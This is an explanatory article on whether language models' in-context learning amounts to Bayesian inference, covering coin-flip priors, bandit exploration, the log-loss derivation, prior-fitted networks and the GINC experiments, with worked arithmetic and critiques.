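# In-Context Learning in Language Models as Bayesian Inference and Decision-Making

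## What Bayesian learning and in-context learning are

In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at a task from material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model is a neural network, today usually a transformer, that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and training sets them so that the model's probabilities fit a very large body of text. One account of in-context learning is that the model in effect does Bayesian inference, starting with probabilities over the tasks that a text might contain, revising them as the text comes in, and predicting from the revised probabilities.

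Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, illustrate the ability with translation. A prompt might contain the pair "English: Happy New Year, French: Bonne année" followed by the unfinished line "English: Thank you French:". A model that continues with "Merci" has done the task correctly from one pair, without any instruction to translate. Such a pair is an *example*, which many papers call a "demonstration" or "shot".

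In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as would fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with them.

They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. In Bayesian terms, these differ only in degree. If the starting probabilities favour a handful of tasks, a couple of examples will identify one, and the result looks like recognition. If they are spread over a great many tasks, identifying one takes more examples, and the result looks more like learning.

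### Updating on a coin

The arithmetic is easiest to see when the prompt is a record of coin flips. Call the coin's probability of heads its bias, $\theta$. The bias is the *latent task* here: the unobserved rule or parameter that generated the data. The *prior* $P(\theta)$ gives each possible bias a probability before any flips, and Bayes' rule turns it into the *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing flips $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

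$$P(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) = \frac{P(x_{1:n}\mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(x_{1:n}\mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each bias's prior probability by the probability of the observed outcome under that bias, then rescale the results so they add up to one.

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8. Someone draws a coin at random and flips three heads and then a tail. A 0.8 coin produces that sequence with probability $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$, sixteen times the 0.0064 for a 0.2 coin. The posterior probability is therefore 16/17 for the 0.8 coin and 1/17 for the 0.2 coin. To predict the next flip, the learner averages the two coins' probabilities of heads using those weights, which gives $\frac{16}{17}\times 0.8 + \frac{1}{17}\times 0.2 = \frac{13}{17}$, or about 0.765.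 This average is the *posterior predictive*. It is slightly below 0.8 because the learner has not ruled out the 0.2 coin.

If we replace the box with a *uniform* prior, under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the sum becomes an integral. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is then $(h+1)/(n+2)$, a result that goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century. Three heads in four flips give 4/6, or about 0.667.

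The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), a member of the family of beta distributions. Under a Beta$(a,b)$ prior, the forecast probability of heads is $a/(a+b)$. Each head adds one to $a$, and each tail adds one to $b$. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, note that the two parameters are sometimes called pseudo-counts, since they behave like flips the learner has already seen. A Beta(20,20) prior represents a fairly firm belief that the coin is close to fair. After the same three heads and one tail, it becomes Beta(23,21), with a forecast of 23/44, or 0.523.

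So the same four flips can lead to forecasts of 0.765, 0.667 and 0.523 without anyone making a mistake. The best forecast depends on where the coin came from.

How fast a learner learns also depends on its prior. For a coin whose true bias is 0.8, the average forecast reaches 0.7 after 4 flips under the uniform prior, but only after 80 under the Beta(20,20) prior. For a fair coin, the Beta(20,20) learner does better. After 4 flips its forecast is typically off by 0.023, compared with 0.167 for the uniform learner, which needs about 480 flips to bring its typical error down to 0.023. *Sample efficiency*, meaning how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, therefore depends on the prior and the set of tasks together.

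In a language model, the latent task in the translation prompt is something like "give the French". According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, the evidence for that task includes the kind of inputs, the kind of outputs and the formatting, as well as the pairing of phrases. The prior is harder to specify. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the distribution of tasks in training determines what a model can infer from a few examples. A researcher can choose that distribution and write it down for coins, but nobody can write it down for the text of the internet. This is why so much of the evidence about in-context learning comes from small transformers trained on synthetic tasks.

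### What a good prior is worth

The usual score for comparing forecasters is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For the fifth flip, the uniform learner gives heads a probability of 0.667 and the Beta(20,20) learner gives it 0.523. If the flip comes up heads, the uniform learner loses 0.585 bits and the Beta(20,20) learner loses 0.936. If it comes up tails, the uniform learner loses more, 1.585 bits against 1.067, because it forecast heads more confidently.

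Next-token training also minimises log loss. When tasks are drawn from a distribution, the posterior predictive that uses that distribution as its prior has the lowest expected log loss. Researchers measure trained networks against this *Bayes-optimal predictor*.

Some loss is unavoidable. Even a forecaster who knows that a coin has bias 0.8 loses 0.722 bits per flip on average, because the flips are random. *Excess loss* is what a predictor loses on average beyond a predictor that knows the latent task. After three heads in four flips of the 0.8 coin, the uniform learner's expected excess loss on the next flip is 0.063 bits and the Beta(20,20) learner's is 0.240. Had the same flips come from a fair coin, the figures would be 0.085 and 0.0015. (Many papers call excess loss "regret". In decision problems regret means lost reward, and keeping the two words apart avoids a good deal of confusion.)

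There is a neat bound on how much excess loss can pile up. The Bayesian's probability for a whole sequence is a weighted sum over latent tasks, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x_{1:n}\mid\theta) \;\ge\; P(\theta^*)\,P(x_{1:n}\mid\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true task. Take logarithms, and the total excess loss comes to at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\theta^*)}$ bits, no matter how long the sequence runs. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use a bound of this kind to show that the average excess loss per observation shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations. For the box with two kinds of coin the bill is one bit in total, ever. With 1,024 equally likely tasks it is ten bits. A uniform prior over all biases gives no single bias a positive probability,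 so the bound does not cover it, and the total creeps upward with the logarithm of the number of flips.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how much a prior that fits the data improves prediction. They trained one small transformer on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly, then tested both on 0.2 and 0.8 coins. An exact Bayesian predictor with the two-coin prior saves 2.290 bits over 256 predictions compared with one that has the uniform prior. The transformer trained on the two coins saved 2.293 bits compared with the other, with a standard error of 0.015. Both networks saw only flips in training, not the biases, so whatever served as their priors came from the training sequences.

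### Order and counts

Under the uniform prior, the probability of three heads followed by a tail is the product of the successive forecasts, $\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\frac15 = \frac1{20}$. For a tail followed by three heads, the factors are different but the product is the same, $\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac24\times\frac35 = \frac1{20}$. Observations are *exchangeable* if their joint probability does not depend on their order.

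Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If the learner treated the flips as independent, seeing heads would never change a forecast. In *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain that the flips do not physically influence one another, but each gives the learner information about the rest. They treat exchangeability as the learner's judgement that order carries no information, not necessarily as a description of any mechanism in the world.

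The judgement has a surprisingly strong consequence. De Finetti's theorem says that any infinite exchangeable sequence has exactly the probabilities it would have if someone first drew a latent distribution from a prior and then drew every observation independently from it. A forecaster whose predictions are exchangeable therefore has an implied prior, whether or not anyone ever wrote one down. That is useful for language models, which yield forecasts and no explicit prior. It also suggests a way to test them without knowing the prior at all. If a prompt's examples are independent draws from one task, a Bayesian who treats them as such should give the same final forecast when someone shuffles them. (A weaker condition, the martingale property, requires only that a learner's present forecast equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later.)

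If order does not matter, a learner can ignore it. For the coin, the numbers of heads and tails contain all the information the flips provide about the bias. A summary with this property is called a *sufficient statistic*. Ten flips have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts of heads.

Ortega and colleagues looked for this kind of summary inside a trained network. An ideal coin predictor has one state for each pair of head and tail counts, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state. Together, these states form a lattice. They trained a small recurrent network (an older design that carries memory from one step to the next) on sequences of ten flips, only to predict the next flip. When they projected the network's memory onto two dimensions, its states formed a lattice very like the ideal one, so the network had learned to keep something close to a tally.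 They compared the lattices by eye, and they caution that training may not find the most economical summary, that different runs can settle on different internal states, and that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises.

The sufficient statistics depend on the assumed source. If each flip depended on the one before it, a learner would need to count the four kinds of transition between flips, not just the heads and tails.

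### From forecasts to actions

Forecasting a coin's flips doesn't affect them, but a learner's actions bring rewards and determine what it observes. For a single isolated choice, a Bayesian learner computes each action's expected reward under the posterior and takes the action with the highest. Repeated choices are more complicated because what the learner observes after one action can inform later ones.

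The standard model is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability, and can find out about an arm only by pulling it. *Regret* measures the reward that the gambler loses by not always pulling the best arm. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it over $n$ pulls as

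$$R(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t})\right]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{I_t}$ that of the arm chosen on pull $t$. Averaging this over a prior on the arms gives the Bayesian regret.

A *greedy* gambler always pulls the arm that looks best so far. Russo and colleagues show how this goes wrong. Suppose arm 1 has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls, arm 2 has paid 400 times in 1,000, and arm 3 has paid twice in 5. A greedy gambler pulls arm 1 and will very probably keep pulling it forever. But five pulls reveal little about arm 3, and its true payout rate might well be above 0.6. If many pulls remain, the gambler should use some of them to find out. This is *exploration*, as opposed to *exploitation* of what the gambler already knows. Arm 2 isn't worth exploring, because a thousand pulls have all but ruled it out as the best arm, so a gambler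 who explores by choosing at random between arms 2 and 3 wastes half of those pulls.

*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and handles this with one random draw before each pull. The gambler draws a set of payout probabilities from the posterior, pulls the arm that is best under those probabilities, and updates the posterior with the result. The gambler therefore pulls each arm with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one. In the three-arm case, Russo and colleagues give those probabilities as about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

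Ortega and colleagues describe the method as sampling from a posterior predictive over the actions of an expert who knows the task, so a network could in principle learn it the same way it learns to predict coin flips. The method does not plan, since each draw ignores how many pulls are left and what information a pull would provide.

The *Bayes-adaptive policy* does account for these things. It maximises expected total reward, including the value of what the learner will learn from each action. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes Duff's 2002 formulation, which makes this an ordinary planning problem by treating the learner's posterior as part of the state. In a bandit, the state is then the tally for every arm plus the number of pulls left. Each pull moves the learner to a new tally with known probabilities, so one can find the best policy by working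 backward from the last pull. This method needs no separate bonus for exploration, because information is already valued to the extent that it improves later choices. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that optimal exploration therefore doesn't try to reduce uncertainty that is irrelevant to those choices.

### Three pulls or four

A choice between two arms illustrates this planning. The gambler knows that arm K pays 1 with probability 0.6. Arm U pays 1 with a fixed probability, but the gambler knows nothing about its value. The gambler's prior over that probability is therefore uniform, which gives arm U an expected payout of 0.5. Bellman studied a problem of this type, with one known arm, in 1956.

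Pulling K gives the learner no new information. If K is the right choice now, it will still be the right choice on the next pull, because the learner's beliefs will be the same and there will be less time to use any discovery. So the learner only has to decide whether to start with U and, if so, when to switch to K.

With three pulls left, staying with K yields an average of $3\times0.6 = 1.800$. Trying U first yields an average of 0.5 on the first pull, and then there are two cases.

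- U pays, with probability 1/2. Its expected payout rises to 2/3, and the gambler should pull it again. If it pays a second time, the expected payout is 3/4 and the last pull goes to U as well. If it fails, the expected payout falls to 1/2 and the last pull goes to K. The two remaining pulls are worth $\frac23 + \frac23\times\frac34 + \frac13\times0.6 = 1.367$.
- U fails, with probability 1/2. Its expected payout drops to 1/3 and the gambler goes back to K for both remaining pulls, worth 1.2.

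The total is $0.5 + \frac12\times1.367 + \frac12\times1.2 = 1.783$. This is less than 1.800, so the gambler should stay with K.

With four pulls left, pulling K every time is worth 2.400. If the gambler tries U and it fails, the remaining three pulls go to K and are worth 1.8. If U pays, the gambler pulls it again. A second success raises U's expected payout to 3/4, so the gambler stays with U, and the last two pulls are worth $\frac34+\frac34\times\frac45+\frac14\times\frac35 = 1.5$. If the second pull fails, the gambler returns to K for the last two pulls, which are worth 1.2. The three pulls after a first success are therefore worth $\frac23+\frac23\times1.5+\frac13\times1.2 = 2.067$. Trying U first is worth $0.5+\frac12\times2.067+\frac12\times1.8 = 2.433$, so the unknown arm is now the better choice.

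The arms and the gambler's beliefs are the same in both cases. In both, the first pull of U gives up 0.1 in expected reward. Half the time it reveals a promising arm, which adds 0.167 to the expected reward with two pulls left and 0.267 with three. The average gain is therefore about 0.083 with two pulls left, which is less than the 0.1 given up, and about 0.133 with three, which is more.

Other strategies can go through the same sums:

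| Strategy | Expected reward, three pulls | Expected reward, four pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing both arms' probabilities | 2.040 | 2.720 |
| Bayes-adaptive policy | 1.800 | 2.433 |
| Greedy (always K) | 1.800 | 2.400 |
| Posterior sampling | 1.725 | 2.325 |

A strategy's Bayesian regret is the value in the top row minus the value in its own row. Posterior sampling comes last because it pulls U first with probability 0.4, which is the probability that U beats 0.6. It would do this even if only one pull remained, when there is no reason to learn about U. Posterior sampling does worst in short games like this one. In a long game, it finds out whether U is better and rarely pulls the worse arm once the posterior settles, whereas the greedy gambler never finds out.

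Finding the exact answer takes much more computation as the numbers of arms and pulls grow. Lattimore reports a shortcut from 1956 by Bradt and colleagues for one unknown arm beside a known one. The player computes an index for the unknown arm from its posterior and the number of pulls left, pulls that arm while the index exceeds the known payout, and then switches permanently to the known arm. There is no such exact rule for several unknown arms and a fixed number of pulls. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) recounts that in 1964 Steck ran the backward calculation for two unknown arms on a Univac 1105 computer, for up to 25 pulls. A hundred pulls of two unknown arms allow about 4.6 million different tallies, and with ten arms the number passes $10^{22}$. No trained network can store an answer for each of that many tallies, so one that acts well must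 have found some approximation.

The greedy gambler in the table has a flawless posterior but, with four pulls left, still makes the wrong choice. Good forecasts therefore do not guarantee good actions, so there are two questions to ask about a language model. The first is whether it predicts as a Bayesian would. The second is whether it acts as a Bayesian would, giving up a little reward now when, and only when, enough pulls remain to earn it back. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 give conflicting evidence on the first question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models data from sources with hidden states and recovered a close approximation of the correct posterior from the models' internal activations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models generally violate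 Bayes' rule when they update in context.

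## The case that next-token prediction amounts to Bayesian updating

The main reason to expect a language model to update like a Bayesian is its training loss. Suppose each training sequence comes from its own randomly drawn task, and the network sees the sequence but not the task. The network then reaches the lowest possible log loss only if it outputs the posterior predictive distribution after every prefix. It can learn to do this from the training data, without Bayes' rule being programmed in.

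Suppose, for example, that a network trains on 1,000 sequences from the box with two kinds of coin, 500 from coins with bias 0.8 and 500 from coins with bias 0.2. About 400 sequences in the first group begin with a head, and about 320 of those have a second head. About 100 in the second group begin with a head, and about 20 of those have a second head. In total, about 500 sequences begin with a head, and about 340 of them have a head next. The forecast that best fits these sequences is 340/500, or 0.68.

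Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8, so the probability of a second head is $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$. The numbers agree because 0.8 coins are over-represented among sequences that begin with a head, in exactly the proportion Bayes' rule gives. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule before they reach the network.

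### The derivation

Write $q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ for the probability that the network gives to the next observation after the prefix $x_{<t}$. Its expected log loss at step $t$ is an average over tasks and over the sequences that each task produces:

$$L_t(q) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_{x_{1:t}} P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta)\,\big[-\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big]$$

The task $\theta$ affects how often each sequence occurs, but it does not appear inside the brackets because the network does not receive it as input. We can therefore sum over tasks first, which leaves an average over the mixture $P(x_{1:t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta)$.

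Next, split the mixture into the probability of the prefix and the probability of what follows it. By Bayes' rule the second factor is

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

which is the posterior predictive. Finally, add and subtract its logarithm inside the average:

$$L_t(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

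The first term is the loss of the posterior predictive, which no choice of network changes. The second is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. A KL divergence is the average extra log loss from forecasting $q$ when outcomes follow $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $P$ are identical. Therefore, at every prefix that training can produce, the posterior predictive is the only forecast that minimises the loss. After one head in the coin example, the unavoidable loss is 0.904 bits. Forecasting 0.8 instead of 0.68 adds 0.058 bits, and forecasting 0.5 adds 0.096.

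This establishes which forecasts are best but not how a network computes them. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables of data, describes the model as marginalising the latent task rather than inferring it explicitly. The forecasts are already averages over tasks, and the network need not contain a list of tasks with probabilities. For coin flips, it could compute the forecasts from a tally of heads and tails.

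Ortega and colleagues use the derivation to interpret memory-based meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks and then adapts to a new one using only its memory. The memory must be able to hold a sufficient statistic and must start in the same state for every sequence. They call the Bayesian update *amortised* because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and each new sequence then needs only a pass through the network, which takes little computation.

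The derivation does not require observations to be independent or exchangeable. The probability $P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$ can depend on the entire prefix, including its order, so the result might apply to text.

### Choosing the prior by choosing the data

If the training distribution acts as the prior, a researcher can choose any prior that a computer can sample from. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* to build the *prior-data fitted network*. They draw a task from the prior, generate a small dataset from it, hide some of the labels, and train a transformer to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset. After training on millions of such datasets, the network can take a real dataset and make predictions in one forward pass. The same identity justifies the method, because the training loss equals the expected KL divergence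 from the posterior predictive plus a constant.

This approach is attractive because sampling from a prior is usually easy, while computing its posterior is usually hard. The network's forecasts were nearly indistinguishable from the exact answer for one family of priors over smooth functions, where an exact answer exists. In a case without an exact answer, the network came closer than two standard approximations and ran at least 200 times faster. Müller and colleagues also tried 20 small real-world tables with 30 labelled rows each. A network trained only on data from randomly generated neural networks had a better average rank than XGBoost, a widely used method for tables. The network took 13 seconds in total, while XGBoost took over 20 hours, most of it presumably spent searching for good settings.

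Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, applied the idea to text. They trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of artificial data and no natural text. Each training sequence came from a new artificial "language", a small random network of a few dozen variables that influence one another over time and emit one byte per step. They then gave the transformer Wikipedia articles in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as guessing uniformly, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes of context.

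Wikipedia does not come from Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's prior, so the minimiser result cannot guarantee this. Noise in the generator gives every finite string of bytes positive probability, so a posterior predictive exists for English too, but it might have been a poor one. They also chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting models transferred to natural language, so real text influenced the prior even though the network never trained on any. With that qualification, the Wikipedia result is good evidence that a broad prior and a long prompt can substitute for a great deal of training on the target.

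### Documents with a hidden concept

All of these networks were trained on sequences that resemble the ones they were later tested on. GPT-3's few-shot prompts, however, are lists of unrelated worked examples, which are rare in the web pages and books it was trained on. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why training on such text should produce in-context learning.

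Their answer is that documents are coherent. Someone who reads the first half of a short biography can tell that it is a biography and guess what sort of sentence comes next. In their model, each document has a randomly drawn *concept* that sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a source with an unseen state that changes at random from step to step and emits a token each time. The concept stays fixed within a document, so a language model that predicts well late in the document must have inferred the concept from the earlier part. The same inference enables in-context learning when the examples in a prompt also share a concept.

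Inferring the right concept from a prompt is difficult because prompts join examples in ways that are very improbable in the training text. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with nationalities. Biographies tend to run from name to nationality to occupation, but a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" jumps from a nationality straight to another person's name. The usual theorems about posteriors settling on the truth do not cover this case, because they typically require data that are independent or come from the distribution the learner assumes. The text at each join fits no concept well and might favour a wrong one.

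Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept wins anyway if the examples carry enough information. Let $\theta^*$ be the prompt's concept, $\theta$ a rival, and $k$ the number of tokens in each example. The condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

for every rival. The left side adds up how well each token of an example separates the two concepts. The right side bounds how far an example's unnatural start and the delimiter before it can mislead. Suppose an example supplies three bits of evidence against a rival on average and a join misleads by at most one. Each example then cuts the rival's odds by a factor of four or more, and five examples cut them about a thousandfold. If joins could mislead by four bits, there would be no guarantee, and more examples might make matters worse.

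Longer examples help because the left side grows with $k$ and the right side does not. Xie and colleagues show that when some concepts are too similar to distinguish, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, since similar concepts give similar answers.

The theorem guarantees that, in the limit of infinitely many examples, the model's top-ranked answer is the best one, though the probabilities it assigns could still be inaccurate. It assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in training, that the delimiter is about equally likely under every concept, and that the model fits the training distribution exactly.

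### What happened on GINC

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, a synthetic dataset with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks) on it, then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

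The ablations are stronger evidence. A transformer trained on documents from a single concept did not improve with more examples in the prompt, and neither did one trained on random transitions, although its training data included every possible pair of successive tokens. So in this setting the mixture of concepts matters, and variety alone isn't enough. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts, which fits the view that the model can identify concepts from its training but cannot learn new ones.

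A model with a lower loss can still do worse on prompts. For the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM with 28 million weights got 95.8% of prompts right, while a transformer with 115 million got 84.7%, even though the LSTM's loss on held-out training-type text was slightly higher (1.35 against 1.33). (Xie and colleagues also stress that larger transformers did better than smaller ones at equal loss, but the error bars in that comparison overlap.) This can happen because the derivation weights each prefix's divergence by how often the prefix occurs in training, and prefixes that look like prompts hardly ever occur. If a prefix turns up once in a million sequences, being wrong there by a full bit adds only a millionth of a bit to the average loss. A nearly perfect training loss therefore does very little to constrain what a model does with a prompt.

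Xie and colleagues also tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and found that accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. A Bayesian learner can be sensitive to order if it treats the prompt as one document from a hidden Markov model. Shuffling shouldn't change its forecast if it treats the examples as independent, but under a hidden Markov model they are not independent, and the exact posterior predictive can change with their order. The variation could come from correct inference under an unsuitable model or from approximation error by the four-layer transformer in the test, the weakest of the transformers. Distinguishing these explanations would require the exact posterior predictive for each order.

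In a version of GINC with more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. GPT-3 shows the same dip on some benchmarks. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unusual structure interferes with prediction at first, which would fit the idea that it takes several examples for the signal to outweigh the noise from the joins between them.

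### Splitting the error in two

A theorem about infinitely many examples says little about a prompt with five. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, work with finite numbers. In their setting, nature draws a type of task (a straight-line relation, say, or a curved one), then a particular function $f$ of that type, then noisy examples of it. They measure squared error against the true function. For any prompt, the expected error of a prediction $M$ is

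$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\big] = (M-\bar f)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where $\bar f$ and $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ are the mean and variance of $f$'s value under the posterior. Averaged over prompts, the first part is the *Bayes gap*, the network's distance from the ideal predictor. The second is the *posterior variance*, the error that even the ideal predictor makes because the examples leave the task uncertain.

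Under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the posterior variance after three heads and one tail is 0.032. A network that forecasts 0.70 instead of the correct 0.667 adds a Bayes gap of 0.001. Correcting the forecast would remove about 3% of the network's error, and only more flips can reduce the rest.

The two parts shrink for different reasons. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap, for a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention, by terms of the order of

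$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training prompts, $p$ their length, $m$ the number of features the network can compute from an example, $d$ the dimension of an example, and $\alpha$ a measure of how smoothly the ideal forecast varies with the examples. The last two terms fall with more training data, but the first falls only with a larger network.

The posterior variance comes from uncertainty about the type of task, which shrinks quickly, and uncertainty about the function within that type, which shrinks slowly. Provided each example is on average evidence against the wrong types, their posterior probability falls exponentially, so after a few examples the remaining variance comes from learning the function within the right type. Wakayama and Suzuki infer that benchmarks with few examples mostly measure whether a model recognises the task, while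 those with many measure whether it can learn the details. In their experiments, a GPT-2-style transformer trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear tasks at first made predictions close to those of a Bayesian predictor with the mixture prior, and soon approached those of one that knew the type in advance.

"Provably" in the title needs some care, because the identity holds for any predictor, including a useless one with a large Bayes gap. The bound shows that a particular kind of network approaches the ideal, but only when the training prompts come from the assumed mixture. It does not support Wakayama and Suzuki's suggestion that large language models have so much training data that essentially only the posterior variance remains. More data does not reduce the bound's first term, and if the input distribution differs from the one used in training, their analysis allows the Bayes gap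 to grow with the distance between the two.

### A prior for every prompt

Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, apply Bayesian updating to text generation in general. They imagine a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token, where each row holds the probabilities of the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have $50{,}000^{8000}$ rows, so a language model can only hold a compressed approximation of it. They treat what training supplies as a prior over a row's probabilities, and the prompt as evidence that updates it. They use Dirichlet distributions for the prior, which extend the beta distribution from two outcomes to many and likewise use pseudo-counts.

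Their worked example has a label A that is usual in training and a rare label B. The prompt then uses B where training would lead one to expect A. Two priors give B the same initial probability, 0.032, but differ tenfold in their pseudo-counts:

| Examples labelled B | Probability of B, pseudo-counts 0.3 and 0.01 | Probability of B, pseudo-counts 3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.268 |
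| 2 | 0.870 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.508 |

The size of the pseudo-counts sets how quickly the forecast moves. For example, the uniform and Beta(20,20) priors on a coin both start from one half, but the forecast moves more slowly under Beta(20,20). We therefore cannot infer the size of a model's pseudo-counts from its forecast with no examples. Dalal and Misra propose that larger models adapt to swapped labels faster because they spread their probability over more possibilities and so have smaller pseudo-counts for any two labels. They argue this only in words and do not estimate any model's pseudo-counts, so it remains a conjecture.

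They also gave Llama 3 a private query language for cricket statistics, which they say was in no model's training data. By the third example, the model put high probability on the correct syntax, and it translated a new query correctly. When they replaced the one relevant example with an irrelevant one, the model expressed "losing" with a term for losing the coin toss, the closest match in the remaining examples. This is reasonable, but nearly any account of learning from examples would predict rising confidence and a fallback on the closest match. The mathematics also depends on the strong assumption that averaging the internal vectors for two prompts averages their next-token probabilities. Transformers turn vectors into probabilities with an exponential function, which does not in general preserve averages.

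### What has to be true

The case for a real language model rests on several conditions, and they are not equally safe.

1. **The network can represent the posterior predictive.** Ortega and colleagues, Müller and colleagues and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, all make this explicit. It is plausible for coins. For text it is surely false if taken literally, since exact inference over everything that could have produced a document is far beyond a fixed amount of computation per token.
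2. **Training gets close to the minimum, including on prefixes that look like prompts.** The loss of large models is low on average, but as the GINC networks show, that leaves a lot of freedom on rare prefixes.
3. **The prompt's task comes from the training mixture.** Users constantly break this one, and models often cope. The Stanford AI Lab post, which Xie co-wrote, points out that GPT-3 could learn an artificial task that matched sports with animals and vegetables with sports. The post's suggested answer is that a concept may have parts, such as a general skill of relabelling, that recombine into tasks no document contained. That may well be right, but it gives up the simple picture of picking one concept from a list. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, contend that the Bayesian account falls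 short on compositional tasks in particular.
4. **Training text is a mixture over latent tasks, with a fresh draw for each document.** Documents do have topics, genres and authors. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, use the Bayesian argument to motivate the hypothesis that language models represent a document's topics. But web text also repeats itself, which rewards memorising as well as inference.
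5. **Log loss was the last thing the model trained on.** This fails for most models that people actually use, because developers go on to train them with rewards for good answers.

The fifth failure occurs when training changes the target from prediction to reward. Fan works out the ideal result when training maximises reward with a penalty for straying from the original model. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives one answer its correct posterior predictive probability of 0.3 and the alternative 0.7. If the first answer earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the new probability of the first is 0.76. Fan calls the result a generalised posterior, and the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but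 0.76 is wrong as a forecast because the correct probability is still 0.3.

Even if all five conditions held, the conclusion would apply only to how the trained network responds to a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, warns against inferring that gradient training is itself Bayesian updating over the network's weights. It also notes that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

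### Is every predictor a Bayesian?

A more basic objection is that calling a model Bayesian may not rule out any behaviour, because some prior would justify whatever the model answers. Ortega and colleagues ask what comes after 1, 2, 3, 4. A learner should answer 29, absurd as that looks, if its prior strongly favours the polynomial $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$, which produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 29.

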